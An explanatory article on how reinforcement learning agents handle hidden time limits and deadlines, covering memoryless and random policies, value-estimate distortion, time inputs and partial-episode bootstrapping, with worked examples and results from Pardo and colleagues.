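# How reinforcement learning agents learn to act on time without a clock

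## Deadlines, hidden time and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many of its tasks depend on timing. A car has to reach its exit before the episode ends, a walking robot has to lift each foot in rhythm, and a robot cook has to take the soup out of the oven at the right moment. Often the agent's observations don't indicate the time.

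At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, together with the next observation. A step need not last a fixed amount of real time, as Sutton and Barto note in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes and, if it has a memory, what it remembers. An episode is one run of the task, from reset to end. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone mission may end when a fixed simulation time has passed, the battery is empty or the job is done.

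Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the tenth reward from now counts for about 39% of its full value. At $\gamma = 1$, every reward counts in full, and the sum stays finite when episodes have a fixed maximum length.

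A time limit is the step at which the environment ends an episode, regardless of what the agent has done. A deadline is the last step at which an action still earns its reward. The two may fall on the same step, but they don't have to. For example, a kitchen task can let an episode run for 200 steps but give full reward only if the agent takes the soup out of the oven within a few steps of the right time.

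### The gate

An agent stands at an open gate. It can leave at any step from 1 to 10, and leaving ends the episode. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays, and a penalty of 20 if it is still there after step 10. It sees the same view at every step, and rewards are undiscounted.

An agent that leaves at step $k$ has stayed for $k - 1$ steps and earns a reward of $k - 1$, which is 0 at step 1, 4 at step 5 and 9 at step 10. An agent that never leaves earns 10 − 20 = −10. The best possible reward is 9, so leaving one step early reduces the reward by 1 and never leaving reduces it by 19.

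With a clock, the best plan comes from working backwards. At step 10 leaving adds nothing and staying adds 1 − 20 = −19, so the agent should leave. At step 9 staying earns 1 and leads to step 10, from which the agent can still get out for free, so it should stay. The same reasoning covers every earlier step. Write $V(r)$ for the most the agent can still earn when it has $r$ chances to leave. Then

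$$V(1) = 0, \qquad V(r) = 1 + V(r-1) \ \text{ for } r \geq 2,$$

which gives $V(10) = 9$. The right action is "stay" while $r$ is 2 or more and "leave" when $r$ is 1, and the agent's surroundings are identical in both cases.

If the agent has no clock or memory and chooses deterministically, it has only two options. It can leave whenever it sees the gate, so it leaves at step 1 with a return of 0, or it can stay whenever it sees the gate and end with a return of −10.

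### Time as a hidden part of the state

The gate is an extreme case because only time changes there. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) built a task, Queue of Cars, where both time and position matter. The agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit.

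Suppose a car is one slot from the exit and an overtaking attempt leaves it where it is in the remaining tenth of cases. With one step left, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and queueing with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should queue first and overtake only if the car has not moved, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The best action from the same position therefore depends on the time left. In the experiment on the full problem, an agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt its risks to it. Agents without that input settled on various worse strategies, depending on the random seed at the start of training.

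The same paper's Last Moment problem resembles the gate problem but places the penalty differently. The agent can stay in place for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. It should therefore jump at the last step. Pardo and colleagues say the best feasible policy for an agent without a clock is to stay in place for the whole episode, which earns nothing.

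In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model behind the loop, the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. At the gate, the number of steps gone by affects the future, so it belongs to the state whether or not the agent observes it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term non-stationary for a policy that depends on the time step, and links such policies to tasks with a finite horizon, where only a limited number of future steps count. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how to turn a finite-horizon task back into an ordinary one by pairing each state with the step number. The gate then becomes ten states instead of one, each with its own best action.

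Pardo and colleagues describe the result as a stack of copies of the environment, one per step, in which every action moves the agent to the next copy. A time-unaware agent, which receives no clock input, cannot tell which copy it is in, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) defines this model with a set of observations and a probability $\Omega(s', a, o)$ of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to hidden state $s'$. At the gate, all ten hidden situations produce the same observation with probability 1.

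This is state aliasing, in which two situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent. Steps 9 and 10 of the gate are an example. Steps 3 and 4 also look the same, but this does no harm because both call for staying. Aliasing limits what a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation, can do even after perfect training. A hidden time limit can also distort the learning itself.

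Memory can remove the aliasing. It usually takes the form of a recurrent network, a neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next by a rule such as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $h$ is the internal state and $o$ the observation. At the gate, the agent could add 1 to a count at every step and leave when the count reaches 10, though training may not produce anything like this counter.

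### Four timing demands

Acting on time can mean four different things, which require different amounts of interval timing (measuring or producing a duration without an external clock).

An agent can often meet a deadline without tracking time, simply by hurrying. A policy is deadline-safe if it reaches the goal by the deadline, whether or not it gets there as fast as possible. An as-soon-as-possible policy, which reaches the goal in the fewest steps, is therefore deadline-safe whenever the deadline is feasible and the outcome of each action is certain. Time becomes important when hurrying has drawbacks, such as the risk of a crash in the queue or the lost reward at the gate.

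Acting at a set moment is stricter than meeting a deadline, because acting early is also an error. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), an agent steps through a video and, at each frame, either moves to the next one or marks an interval and then moves on. One version of the task requires a mark on every fourth frame. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) sets a looser version in a small grid-world kitchen, where putting an onion in an oven starts an invisible timer. To earn the full reward, the agent must take the soup out within a chosen number of steps of the target duration, or on the exact step if that number is zero, and then deliver it.

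In another task in the same kitchen, the oven releases the soup at any time from the target duration onward, and earlier attempts have no effect. Pednekar and colleagues point out that an agent can solve this task perfectly without estimating any duration by trying the oven at every step, because failed attempts have no penalty. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of timing. They look instead at the step when the agent starts trying the oven continuously. A step close to zero suggests that the agent is merely checking, while one close to the target suggests that it has some estimate of the wait.

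The fourth demand is to reproduce an interval. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) adapts a task from experiments on humans and other primates. A "Ready" cue flashes on a screen, and a "Set" cue follows after a random delay. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before it moves its gaze to a "Go" target. It earns a reward if the two durations match within a tolerance. The delays run from 10 to 100 frames in steps of ten, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The agent has to measure each delay before it can reproduce it, so an agent that has learned one fixed duration will fail most trials.

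The gate is formally a deadline, but because every step inside earns a reward, the agent's best policy is to act exactly on step 10.

### Three kinds of clock input

The simplest cure for hidden time is to put it into the observation. Designers do this in three ways, which carry different information.

Elapsed time counts the steps since the episode began. Gymnasium, a software library of reinforcement learning environments, has a ready-made component that appends this count to the observation, either as a whole number or on a scale from 0 to 1. In the examples in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers*, the scaled clock of a pole-balancing task with 500 steps rises by 0.002 per step. (One line of that documentation describes the unscaled number as remaining steps, but the examples start at 0 and count up.)

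Pardo and colleagues supplied the remaining time as a single number between −1 and 1. They note that elapsed time would work equally well if the time limit were fixed, and that the agent could then measure it from the start of the episode. But if the gate closed after step 6 in some episodes and after step 10 in others, with no visible sign of which, an agent at step 6 would need to know the remaining time, not just the elapsed time, to tell whether to leave. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses remaining time in a task that reverses the difficulty of the gate. The agent steers a partly random walk through a hidden automaton and is told the time remaining, but never its own position. The best achievable chance of success, $V(q, r)$, depends on both the hidden position $q$ and the number of steps left $r$.

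Phase is the position within a repeating cycle. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) trained the two-legged robot Cassie with a reward that changes during each stride. The reward falls if there is force on a foot that should be in the air, or if a foot moves when it should be on the ground. The same posture can earn different rewards at different points in the stride, so the policy needs an input that encodes the phase. Siekmann and colleagues used two sine waves, one for each foot. A sine wave takes most of its values twice per cycle, once rising and once falling, so a single reading can still be ambiguous. Their policy was a recurrent network, which can in principle use earlier readings to tell whether a wave is rising or falling.

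A phase clock does not have to run at a steady speed. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), the policy sets how fast the phases of each leg and the spine advance, and can also run them backwards. It receives the resulting phases as input.

Phase does not indicate how many cycles have been completed. At the gate, a phase that repeats every five steps would make step 10 look exactly like step 5, so an agent relying on phase alone would again face aliasing.

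### The intended objective and the reward

A clock gives an agent the time, but whether the agent acts when its designer would like depends on the reward. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whereas training teaches the agent to earn the rewards that the designer supplies. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The reward for captures is a proxy reward, which is easier to supply than a reward for the intended objective and which the designer expects to lead to that objective.

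An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement at escaping. Its return is the same whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favour speed.

Whether the gate's reward is good depends on what the designer wants. If the agent does useful work on every step inside and must leave before the gate shuts, the designer wants it to leave at step 10. If the designer only wants the agent out safely, the same reward makes it wait until the last possible step, where miscounting by one step reduces its total reward by 19. Replacing the reward for each step inside with a penalty of 1 would make the agent leave at step 1, on time but without having done any work.

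Some of the difficulty comes from the tools used to specify rewards. One such tool, the reward machine, is a small automaton that lets a reward depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) observe in *About Time* that traditional reward machines cannot express precise timing constraints, and they propose an extension that lets a designer penalize delay or reward timely action.

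An agent at the gate can therefore fail because it cannot tell step 10 from step 9, or because its reward favours a different step from the one its designer intended. These failures raise two questions. When an agent can't observe the time, does it time its actions using memory, using its own movements, or only by chance? And when does a reward meant to make the agent punctual produce some other behaviour?

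## Acting at once or at random: what a policy without memory can do

An agent can meet some deadlines without tracking time. Suppose a robot has to cross a maze by step 50, its moves are deterministic, and there is nothing to gain on the way. It can take the shortest route, choosing each move from its current position alone. The same memoryless policy works if the deadline changes from one episode to the next.

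Hurrying hurts performance at the gate and in the Queue of Cars, where a memoryless policy does worse than one with a clock.

### Acting with a fixed chance

If the agent's observation never changes, a deterministic memoryless policy acts at step 1 or never acts. The only alternative without memory is to act at random, with the same probability $p$ at every step. To act exactly at step $k$, the agent has to hold back $k-1$ times and then act, which has probability

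$$P(k) = p(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If an agent acts with probability $p$ at each step, the most likely step for its first action is always step 1, whatever the value of $p$, because each further step multiplies the probability by $1-p$. Lowering $p$ moves some of the probability to later steps but also spreads it more thinly. For a given target step $k$, the best choice is $p = 1/k$. With a target of step 10, $p$ is 0.1, and the agent first acts at step 10 in about 3.9% of episodes. For long waits the best chance is roughly $0.37/k$, so it halves when the wait doubles. At step 100 it is about 0.37%.

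Accepting a wider range of steps as a hit raises the success rate roughly in proportion to the width of the range. If any step from 8 to 10 counts, a policy with a fixed chance of acting at each step does best when that chance is about 0.11, and it then succeeds in about 13% of episodes.

### The gate without a clock

At the gate, missing the exact step is not always a disaster, since leaving early still earns something. Write $q = 1-p$ for the chance of staying at each step. The agent is still inside after step $j$ with probability $q^j$. It therefore expects to earn $q + q^2 + \dots + q^{10}$ for the steps it stays, and it pays the penalty of 20 with probability $q^{10}$. Its expected reward is

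$$\frac{q(1-q^{10})}{p} - 20q^{10}.$$

| Chance of leaving per step | Expected reward | Chance of leaving exactly at step 10 | Chance of never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 3.9% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.27 | 1.7 | 1.6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The best fixed chance of leaving at each step is about 0.27, which earns about 1.7 on average. Leaving at once earns 0, and an agent with a clock earns 9. A chance of 0.1 is the most likely to hit step 10, but its average return is negative because in about a third of episodes the agent is still inside when the gate shuts. The best random policy mostly leaves early, collecting about 2.6 on average for its steps inside and losing about 0.9 to the penalty.

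This works only if the agent makes a new random choice at every step. If it tossed one coin at the start of the episode and then always left or always stayed, its expected reward would be between 0 and −10, and it would have to remember the result of the toss.

In *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) use a problem similar to the gate to show how much reward a policy can lose by ignoring the time step. An episode lasts $H$ steps. Staying earns $1/H$ per step, and leaving earns 1 but nothing after that. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then leave, which earns $2 - 1/H$.

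With $H = 10$, that plan earns 1.9, while leaving at once or staying throughout earns 1. A random policy does best by leaving with a chance of about 0.155 per step, which earns about 1.26 on average. Apart from the scale of the rewards, this task is the same as the gate with a penalty of 10 instead of 20. On the gate's scale, halving the penalty raises the best average reward for a random policy from about 1.7 to about 2.6, while a policy with a clock earns 9 under either penalty.

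Decision theorists know a two-step version of the problem as the absent-minded driver. In the version that Yudkowsky (2016), in *absentminded driver*, describes, a driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether the first is already behind them. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who continues with probability $q$ at each exit expects

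$$4q(1-q) + q^2 = 4q - 3q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, while a driver who could remember one exit would get 4.

### The Last Moment problem

Random timing works at the gate because leaving early is a much smaller mistake than staying too long. In the Last Moment problem, jumping early is the serious mistake, and never jumping carries no penalty. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the jump and a penalty of 1 at each later step, so a jump at step $k$ of a $T$-step episode earns $1 - (T-k)$ in total without discounting. A jump at the last step therefore earns 1, a jump one step earlier earns 0, and a jump two steps earlier earns −1.

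Pardo and colleagues state that, without a clock, staying in place is best for any $T$ above 1. The rules allow an exception at $T = 2$ that the paper does not mention. An agent that jumps with probability $p$ at each step earns nothing if it jumps at step 1 and earns 1 if it waits once and then jumps. Its expected reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$.

From $T = 3$ the claim holds. With three steps the expected reward is

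$$-p + p(1-p)^2,$$

which is negative for every $p$ above zero. The reason carries over to longer episodes. The agent jumps at step 1 with probability $p$ and then loses at least 1. It reaches the last step and jumps there with the smaller probability $p(1-p)^{T-1}$, and gains only 1. No other step has a positive total, so any chance of jumping makes the agent worse off than standing still.

The two problems have the same observations and nearly the same best plan, which is to wait until the last step and then act. Whether randomness helps depends on how much the agent loses by acting early and by never acting.

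### The Queue of Cars

In the Queue of Cars, the observation does change with the agent's position, so a memoryless policy can overtake in some slots and queue in others, but it cannot respond to the time left.

An agent that always overtakes advances with probability 0.8 per step, so it gets through all nine slots in nine steps with probability $0.8^9$, or about 13%. More time soon stops helping, because in each slot the car eventually either advances or crashes, with odds of eight to one (0.8 to 0.1 per step). Even with unlimited time, the agent gets through all nine slots with probability $(8/9)^9$, or about 35%. An agent that only queues never crashes, but it advances with probability only 0.5 per step, so it arrives within nine steps in 0.2% of episodes and within 30 steps in 99%.

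The table compares these policies with one that picks each of the two actions with equal probability at every step, and with the best policy with access to the remaining time. The values follow from the task's probabilities.

| Steps available | Always overtake | Always queue | Coin toss at each step | Best policy with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13% | 0.2% | 2% | 13% |
| 12 | 34% | 7% | 25% | 40% |
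| 15 | 35% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 18 | 35% | 59% | 50% | 79% |
| 30 | 35% | 99% | 51% | over 99% |

No fixed mixture of overtaking and queueing suits every amount of time left. Of the three memoryless policies, always overtaking is best when the time limit is 12 steps, flipping a coin when it is 15, and always queueing when it is 18, but each does poorly at another limit.

Using the position helps only a little. All nine slots are alike, so the success rate of a deterministic memoryless policy depends only on how many slots it overtakes in. With 18 steps, the best such policy overtakes in just one slot and succeeds in 60% of episodes. The policy with a clock succeeds in 79% from the same start.

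Its advantage comes from changing plan during an episode. Let $A$ be the chance of success from one slot nearer the exit and $B$ the chance from the current slot, both with one step fewer remaining. Queueing then succeeds with probability $0.5A + 0.5B$, and overtaking with $0.8A + 0.1B$. Queueing is better when

$$B > 0.75A,$$

that is, when losing a step without moving would leave the car with more than three quarters of the chance it would have had by moving. At the starting slot the agent should overtake if it has 12 steps or fewer and queue if it has 13 or more. With five slots to go, the switch comes between 7 and 8 steps. A car that has been lucky can therefore go back to queueing, and an unlucky one can start taking risks.

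Pardo and colleagues trained their agents on this task with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common learning method that here gives each action a probability, so even the agents without a clock could mix the two actions in each slot, but only in fixed proportions. The limit on memoryless policies explains why these agents could not adapt to the time left. It does not explain why their strategies differed from one random seed to the next, since an ideal learner would have found the best fixed combination every time.

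*Optimal Time-Abstract Schedulers for CTMDPs and Markov Games* (Rabe and Schewe, 2010) studies an agent that must reach a goal before a fixed time runs out, when each step takes a random amount of real time. The agent can count its steps but never sees a clock. Rabe and Schewe prove that some optimal policy under these conditions needs the count only for a limited number of steps. After that, it can hurry for good by following a memoryless rule, which picks the action most likely to reach the goal on the next step and breaks ties by looking one step further ahead, and so on.

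The switch makes sense because a long count means little time probably remains. The chance of getting several more steps then shrinks faster than the chance of getting one, so a plan that pays off later is worth less than a smaller chance of a payoff now. Before the switch, the best action may depend on the count.

Rabe and Schewe also prove that choosing actions at random never improves on the best policy that counts steps. At the gate, too, randomness helps only when the agent can't count steps, and it works less well than counting would.

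### Random policies and hidden states in general

Hidden time is one kind of hidden state, a problem researchers studied well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) gave a minimal example with two states that look the same but require different actions. In each state, the right action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves it in place.

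With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees the state is right at every step and earns a return of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy always picks the same action, so at best it is right once and then wrong forever, for a return of $1 - 9 = -8$. A policy that picks its action by flipping a fair coin is right half the time and earns 0 on average.

All these returns, and so the gaps between them, grow in proportion to $R$. Singh and colleagues conclude that a random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one and still arbitrarily worse than the best policy that sees the state. They compare the benefit of randomness here with game theory, where players may need random strategies because the opponent's move is hidden.

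An agent that alternates between the two actions does better in this example than one that flips a coin. Its first action may be wrong, but every later one is right, so it earns at least $-1 + 9 = 8$. It only needs to know whether the current step is odd or even. Singh and colleagues still left such policies out of their search, because a policy that varies with time requires remembering how much time has passed.

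*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) studies policies that choose actions from the current observation and a counter that repeats every $L$ steps, a form of the phase clock. In one example, the agent moves along a row of cells, many of which look alike. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10.

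The best deterministic policy without a counter earns 4.022. A counter of period 3 raises this to 7.479, and one of period 9 to 9.607. A longer period doesn't always help. Period 2 adds nothing, period 4 earns 6.184, which is less than period 3, and period 10 earns 8.810, which is less than period 9. Sinha and colleagues explain that a longer counter is guaranteed to do at least as well only if its period is a multiple of the shorter one's. For example, a policy that repeats every three steps can run on a counter of period 6 but not on one of period 4.

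At the gate, the reward rises steadily as the counter gets longer. With a period of $L$ steps, up to 10, a deterministic agent can leave the first time the counter reaches its last value and earn $L-1$. With a period of five steps it earns 4, which is less than half of what it would earn with a full clock but more than twice the best random reward. If the agent leaves at that point with probability about 0.87 instead of always, it sometimes stays until step 10, and its average reward rises to about 4.3.

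The amount of randomness a memoryless policy needs in general is less clear than the two-state example suggests. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, find that the best memoryless policies under partial observability are generally random, but that at least one of them always needs only limited randomness. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes randomness as a way to simulate memory "to a certain extent".

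Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, are more cautious. They list several works that reported an advantage for random policies, including Williams and Singh's *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, but say that Cohen and Parmentier's 2023 results call into question how general this advantage is. In their view, whether random policies do better depends heavily on what the observations reveal. They prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety matter.

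Van Zuijlen and Antunes use the term "memoryless" for policies with a separate rule for each time step. Such a policy remembers no past observations, but it has a clock. It would solve the gate perfectly, since its rule for step 10 can differ from its rule for step 9.

Even the best memoryless policy may be impractical to find. Van Zuijlen and Antunes say the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Their own algorithm improves the rule for one time step at a time and stops when no single change of this kind helps, so it can miss the best policy. Still, memoryless policies do better on many problems than on the gate. Van Zuijlen and Antunes report that Cohen and Parmentier's memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value in 60% of a large set of test problems.

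Pardo and colleagues give several reasons why agents without a clock often do fairly well. The time limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it, or a low discount factor may reduce its influence. The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times. The observation may also contain clues that let a memoryless policy infer the time, such as the distance a walking robot has covered. Deverett and colleagues trained a memoryless network that created its own clue by moving its gaze.

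## Learning under a time limit the agent cannot see

Even when a task has a good memoryless policy, training can fail to find it. Many learning methods rely on estimates of future reward, and a time limit the agent cannot observe distorts those estimates.

### One state, two targets

A value estimate $\hat{v}(s)$ is the learner's current guess at the return from state $s$ onward. The learner can wait for the episode to end and then move its guess towards the return that followed. Many methods instead use bootstrapping, in which the learner moves its guess after each step towards a target computed from the reward just received and the guess for the next state.

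For an agent that receives the remaining time as an input, Pardo and colleagues define the target after a step that gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$ as

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\, T-t-1) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T-t-1$ is the number of steps left after the move. This agent has a separate estimate for each amount of time left, so an update at the last step doesn't affect the estimates for earlier steps. An agent without a clock has only one estimate per state. If it passes through a state in mid-episode, the target includes a future. If it passes through the same state at the last step, the target is the reward alone. The estimate settles somewhere between the two.

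How often a step from a given state ends the episode depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that, with a time limit of $T$ steps, one in $T$ of the agent's steps from its starting state ends the episode if it stays there, but none do if it always moves away.

The gate example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that keeps one estimate for each action in each state and assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step. Leaving is worth 0. At steps 1 to 9, the target for staying is 1 plus the higher of the two estimates, and at step 10 it is 1 − 20 = −19.

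If the training data come from an agent that always stays, a tenth of the updates for staying come from step 10. The estimate for staying settles at (9 × 1 − 19)/10 = −1, so the learner learns to leave at once. If the data come from an agent that tosses a coin at each step, only one in 1,023 of its decisions to stay comes at step 10. The estimate for staying then climbs to 1,003, although no agent can earn more than 9, and the learner learns to stay at every step, which earns −10. A learner that trains on its own recent behaviour can swing between leaving at once and always staying.

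### The Two-Goal Gridworld

At the gate, no memoryless policy does well, so poor performance reflects both the learner's errors and the policy's limits. Pardo and colleagues separated these two causes in a small task, the Two-Goal Gridworld. Reaching the top-right cell gives a reward of 50, reaching the bottom-left cell gives 20, and either one ends the episode. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

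The best policy here depends only on the agent's position, so it doesn't need a clock. An agent that starts within three moves of a goal always has enough time to reach it, so it should walk there. One that starts further away should stay where it is.

Pardo and colleagues trained Q-learning on random actions until the estimates converged. Next to the larger goal, a single move earns 50 − 1 = 49 however much time is left. In other cells, a third of the updates come from the last step and include no future. For a cell that is not next to a goal, the estimate therefore satisfies

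$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma \max_{s' \in N(s)} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66 \max_{s' \in N(s)} v(s'),$$

where $N(s)$ is the set of neighbouring cells. The hidden limit acts like a lower discount factor, 0.66 instead of 0.99. A discount makes a distant reward smaller but never removes it, whereas a three-step limit puts anything more than three moves away out of reach.

The table compares this formula's estimates with the most an agent can really earn, for cells whose nearest goal is the larger one.

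| Moves to the larger goal | Estimate without a clock | Best return, 3 steps left | Best return, 2 steps left | Best return, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a cell two moves from the goal, the estimate of 31 is the correct average return over the three possible times for an agent that always walks towards the goal. For a cell three moves away, the estimate of 20 is too high. Walking earns 46 with three steps left but loses 2 with two steps left and 1 with one, so the average is about 14. From four moves away, the agent can never reach the goal in time, but the estimate is still 12.

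Because the trained agent cannot see the time limit, it always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, and loses reward on the wasted moves. An agent with a separate table of estimates for each time step learned to stay put in those cases.

Methods that wait for the complete return avoid this leak. Pardo and colleagues give the example of REINFORCE, a policy-learning method. From four moves away, the agent never reaches the goal before the episode ends, so moving never earns a return above −1 and staying looks better. An agent trained this way still can't tell one time step from another, so it can't learn to save its jump for the last step of the Last Moment problem.

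### Real limits and training limits

The gate closes after step 10, so the time limit is part of the task. In many other tasks, the designer adds a limit only for training, because frequent resets expose the agent to a wider range of situations. For example, a walking robot should keep walking after step 1,000, even if the simulator always resets it then.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the race really ends at the finish line, the agent can cross it at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the end is only a cut-off in training, the agent should drive as if the race continued, which is slower over those laps but safer.

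When the limit is real, the remedy is to give the agent the remaining time and use the first target above. When it is a training convenience, the learner should bootstrap at the cut-off as it does at any other step. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The target becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.} \end{cases}$$

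This works because the value of a state in an unlimited task splits into two parts,

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n}\right] + \gamma^{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(S_{t+n})\right],$$

where the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ with $n$ steps left before the cut-off. The first part is the expected return up to the cut-off, and the second is the discounted value of the state in which the cut-off leaves the agent. A learner that treats the cut-off as a real end drops the second part. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that part has a weight of about 5% when 300 steps remain and 61% when 50 remain. If a task pays 1 per step forever, every state is worth 100. At the cut-off the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but without bootstrapping it is 1.

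In the Two-Goal Gridworld, continued bootstrapping taught the agent to head for the larger goal from every cell, which is the best policy without a time limit. An agent next to the smaller goal can earn 19 by stepping into it. If the larger goal were seven moves away, walking there would be worth about 40, but the formula with false endings gives a value of about 1. The estimate of 12 for a cell four moves from the larger goal is wrong for both versions of the task, since the correct value is 0 if the three-step limit is real and about 45 if it isn't.

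Continued bootstrapping depends on a good estimate of the last state's value. If the agent reaches a state only as the episode is cut off, it never acts from there and so never tests the estimate. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough that the agent also visits such states earlier in an episode.

Another remedy is to let episodes run on. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) computes how far past the nominal limit $T$ an episode must run for the missing rewards to be negligible. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size and the designer accepts an error of $\tau$, the episode needs

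$$\frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

extra steps, rounded up. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.1, that is 688 steps. This method needs no estimate for the last state, but it makes every full-length episode longer.

### Simulated robots with a clock

Pardo and colleagues tested the first remedy on 19 control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input, using ten random seeds per task. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, except in one arm-reaching task with a limit of 50.

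With a discount factor of 0.99, the two versions often improved at the same rate at first, and then the one without a clock levelled off, for example with a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Early in training, the agent usually falls long before the time limit at step 1,000. As it improves, more of its episodes reach the limit, and the conflicting updates become more frequent. With a discount factor of 1, the agent without a clock often got drastically worse during training.

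A pole-balancing task shows why the discount factor matters. The agent earns 1 for each step it keeps the pole up, for at most 1,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value is almost 100 for most of the episode and drops only near the end. An agent that always predicted the average, about 90, would be within 10 of the true value for about the first 840 steps. At $\gamma = 1$, the true value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, so an agent that always predicted the average would be off by about 500 at the start and end. In the experiment, the agent with a clock learned the falling curve at both discount factors, while the agent without one learned a constant.

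The clock also changed the agent's behaviour. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Pardo and colleagues set a limit of 300 steps. The agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a move they call a "photo finish". This added distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. Without a clock and with a discount factor of 1, the agent learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

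The final leap is correct if the task really lasts 300 steps, but if the robot should keep hopping, the leap is a fall it learned from having a clock.

### A million steps from short episodes

The second remedy, continued bootstrapping, suits a robot that should keep going. In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper on episodes of at most 200 steps and tested it on episodes of up to a million. Across 40 seeds, standard PPO lasted at most 7,238 steps, and it reached that figure with only one seed. With continued bootstrapping, the robot reached the million-step limit seven times, each time hopping for the equivalent of more than two hours. Most test episodes still ended much earlier.

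The 2018 version of the paper repeated the test with 300-step training episodes and added a two-legged walker. Continued bootstrapping again clearly beat standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

The workshop paper also describes a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The best test episode reached 36 targets with continued bootstrapping and 21 without. The task has no natural end, so training episodes ended only at the time limit, and standard PPO treated each of these cutoffs as a real ending.

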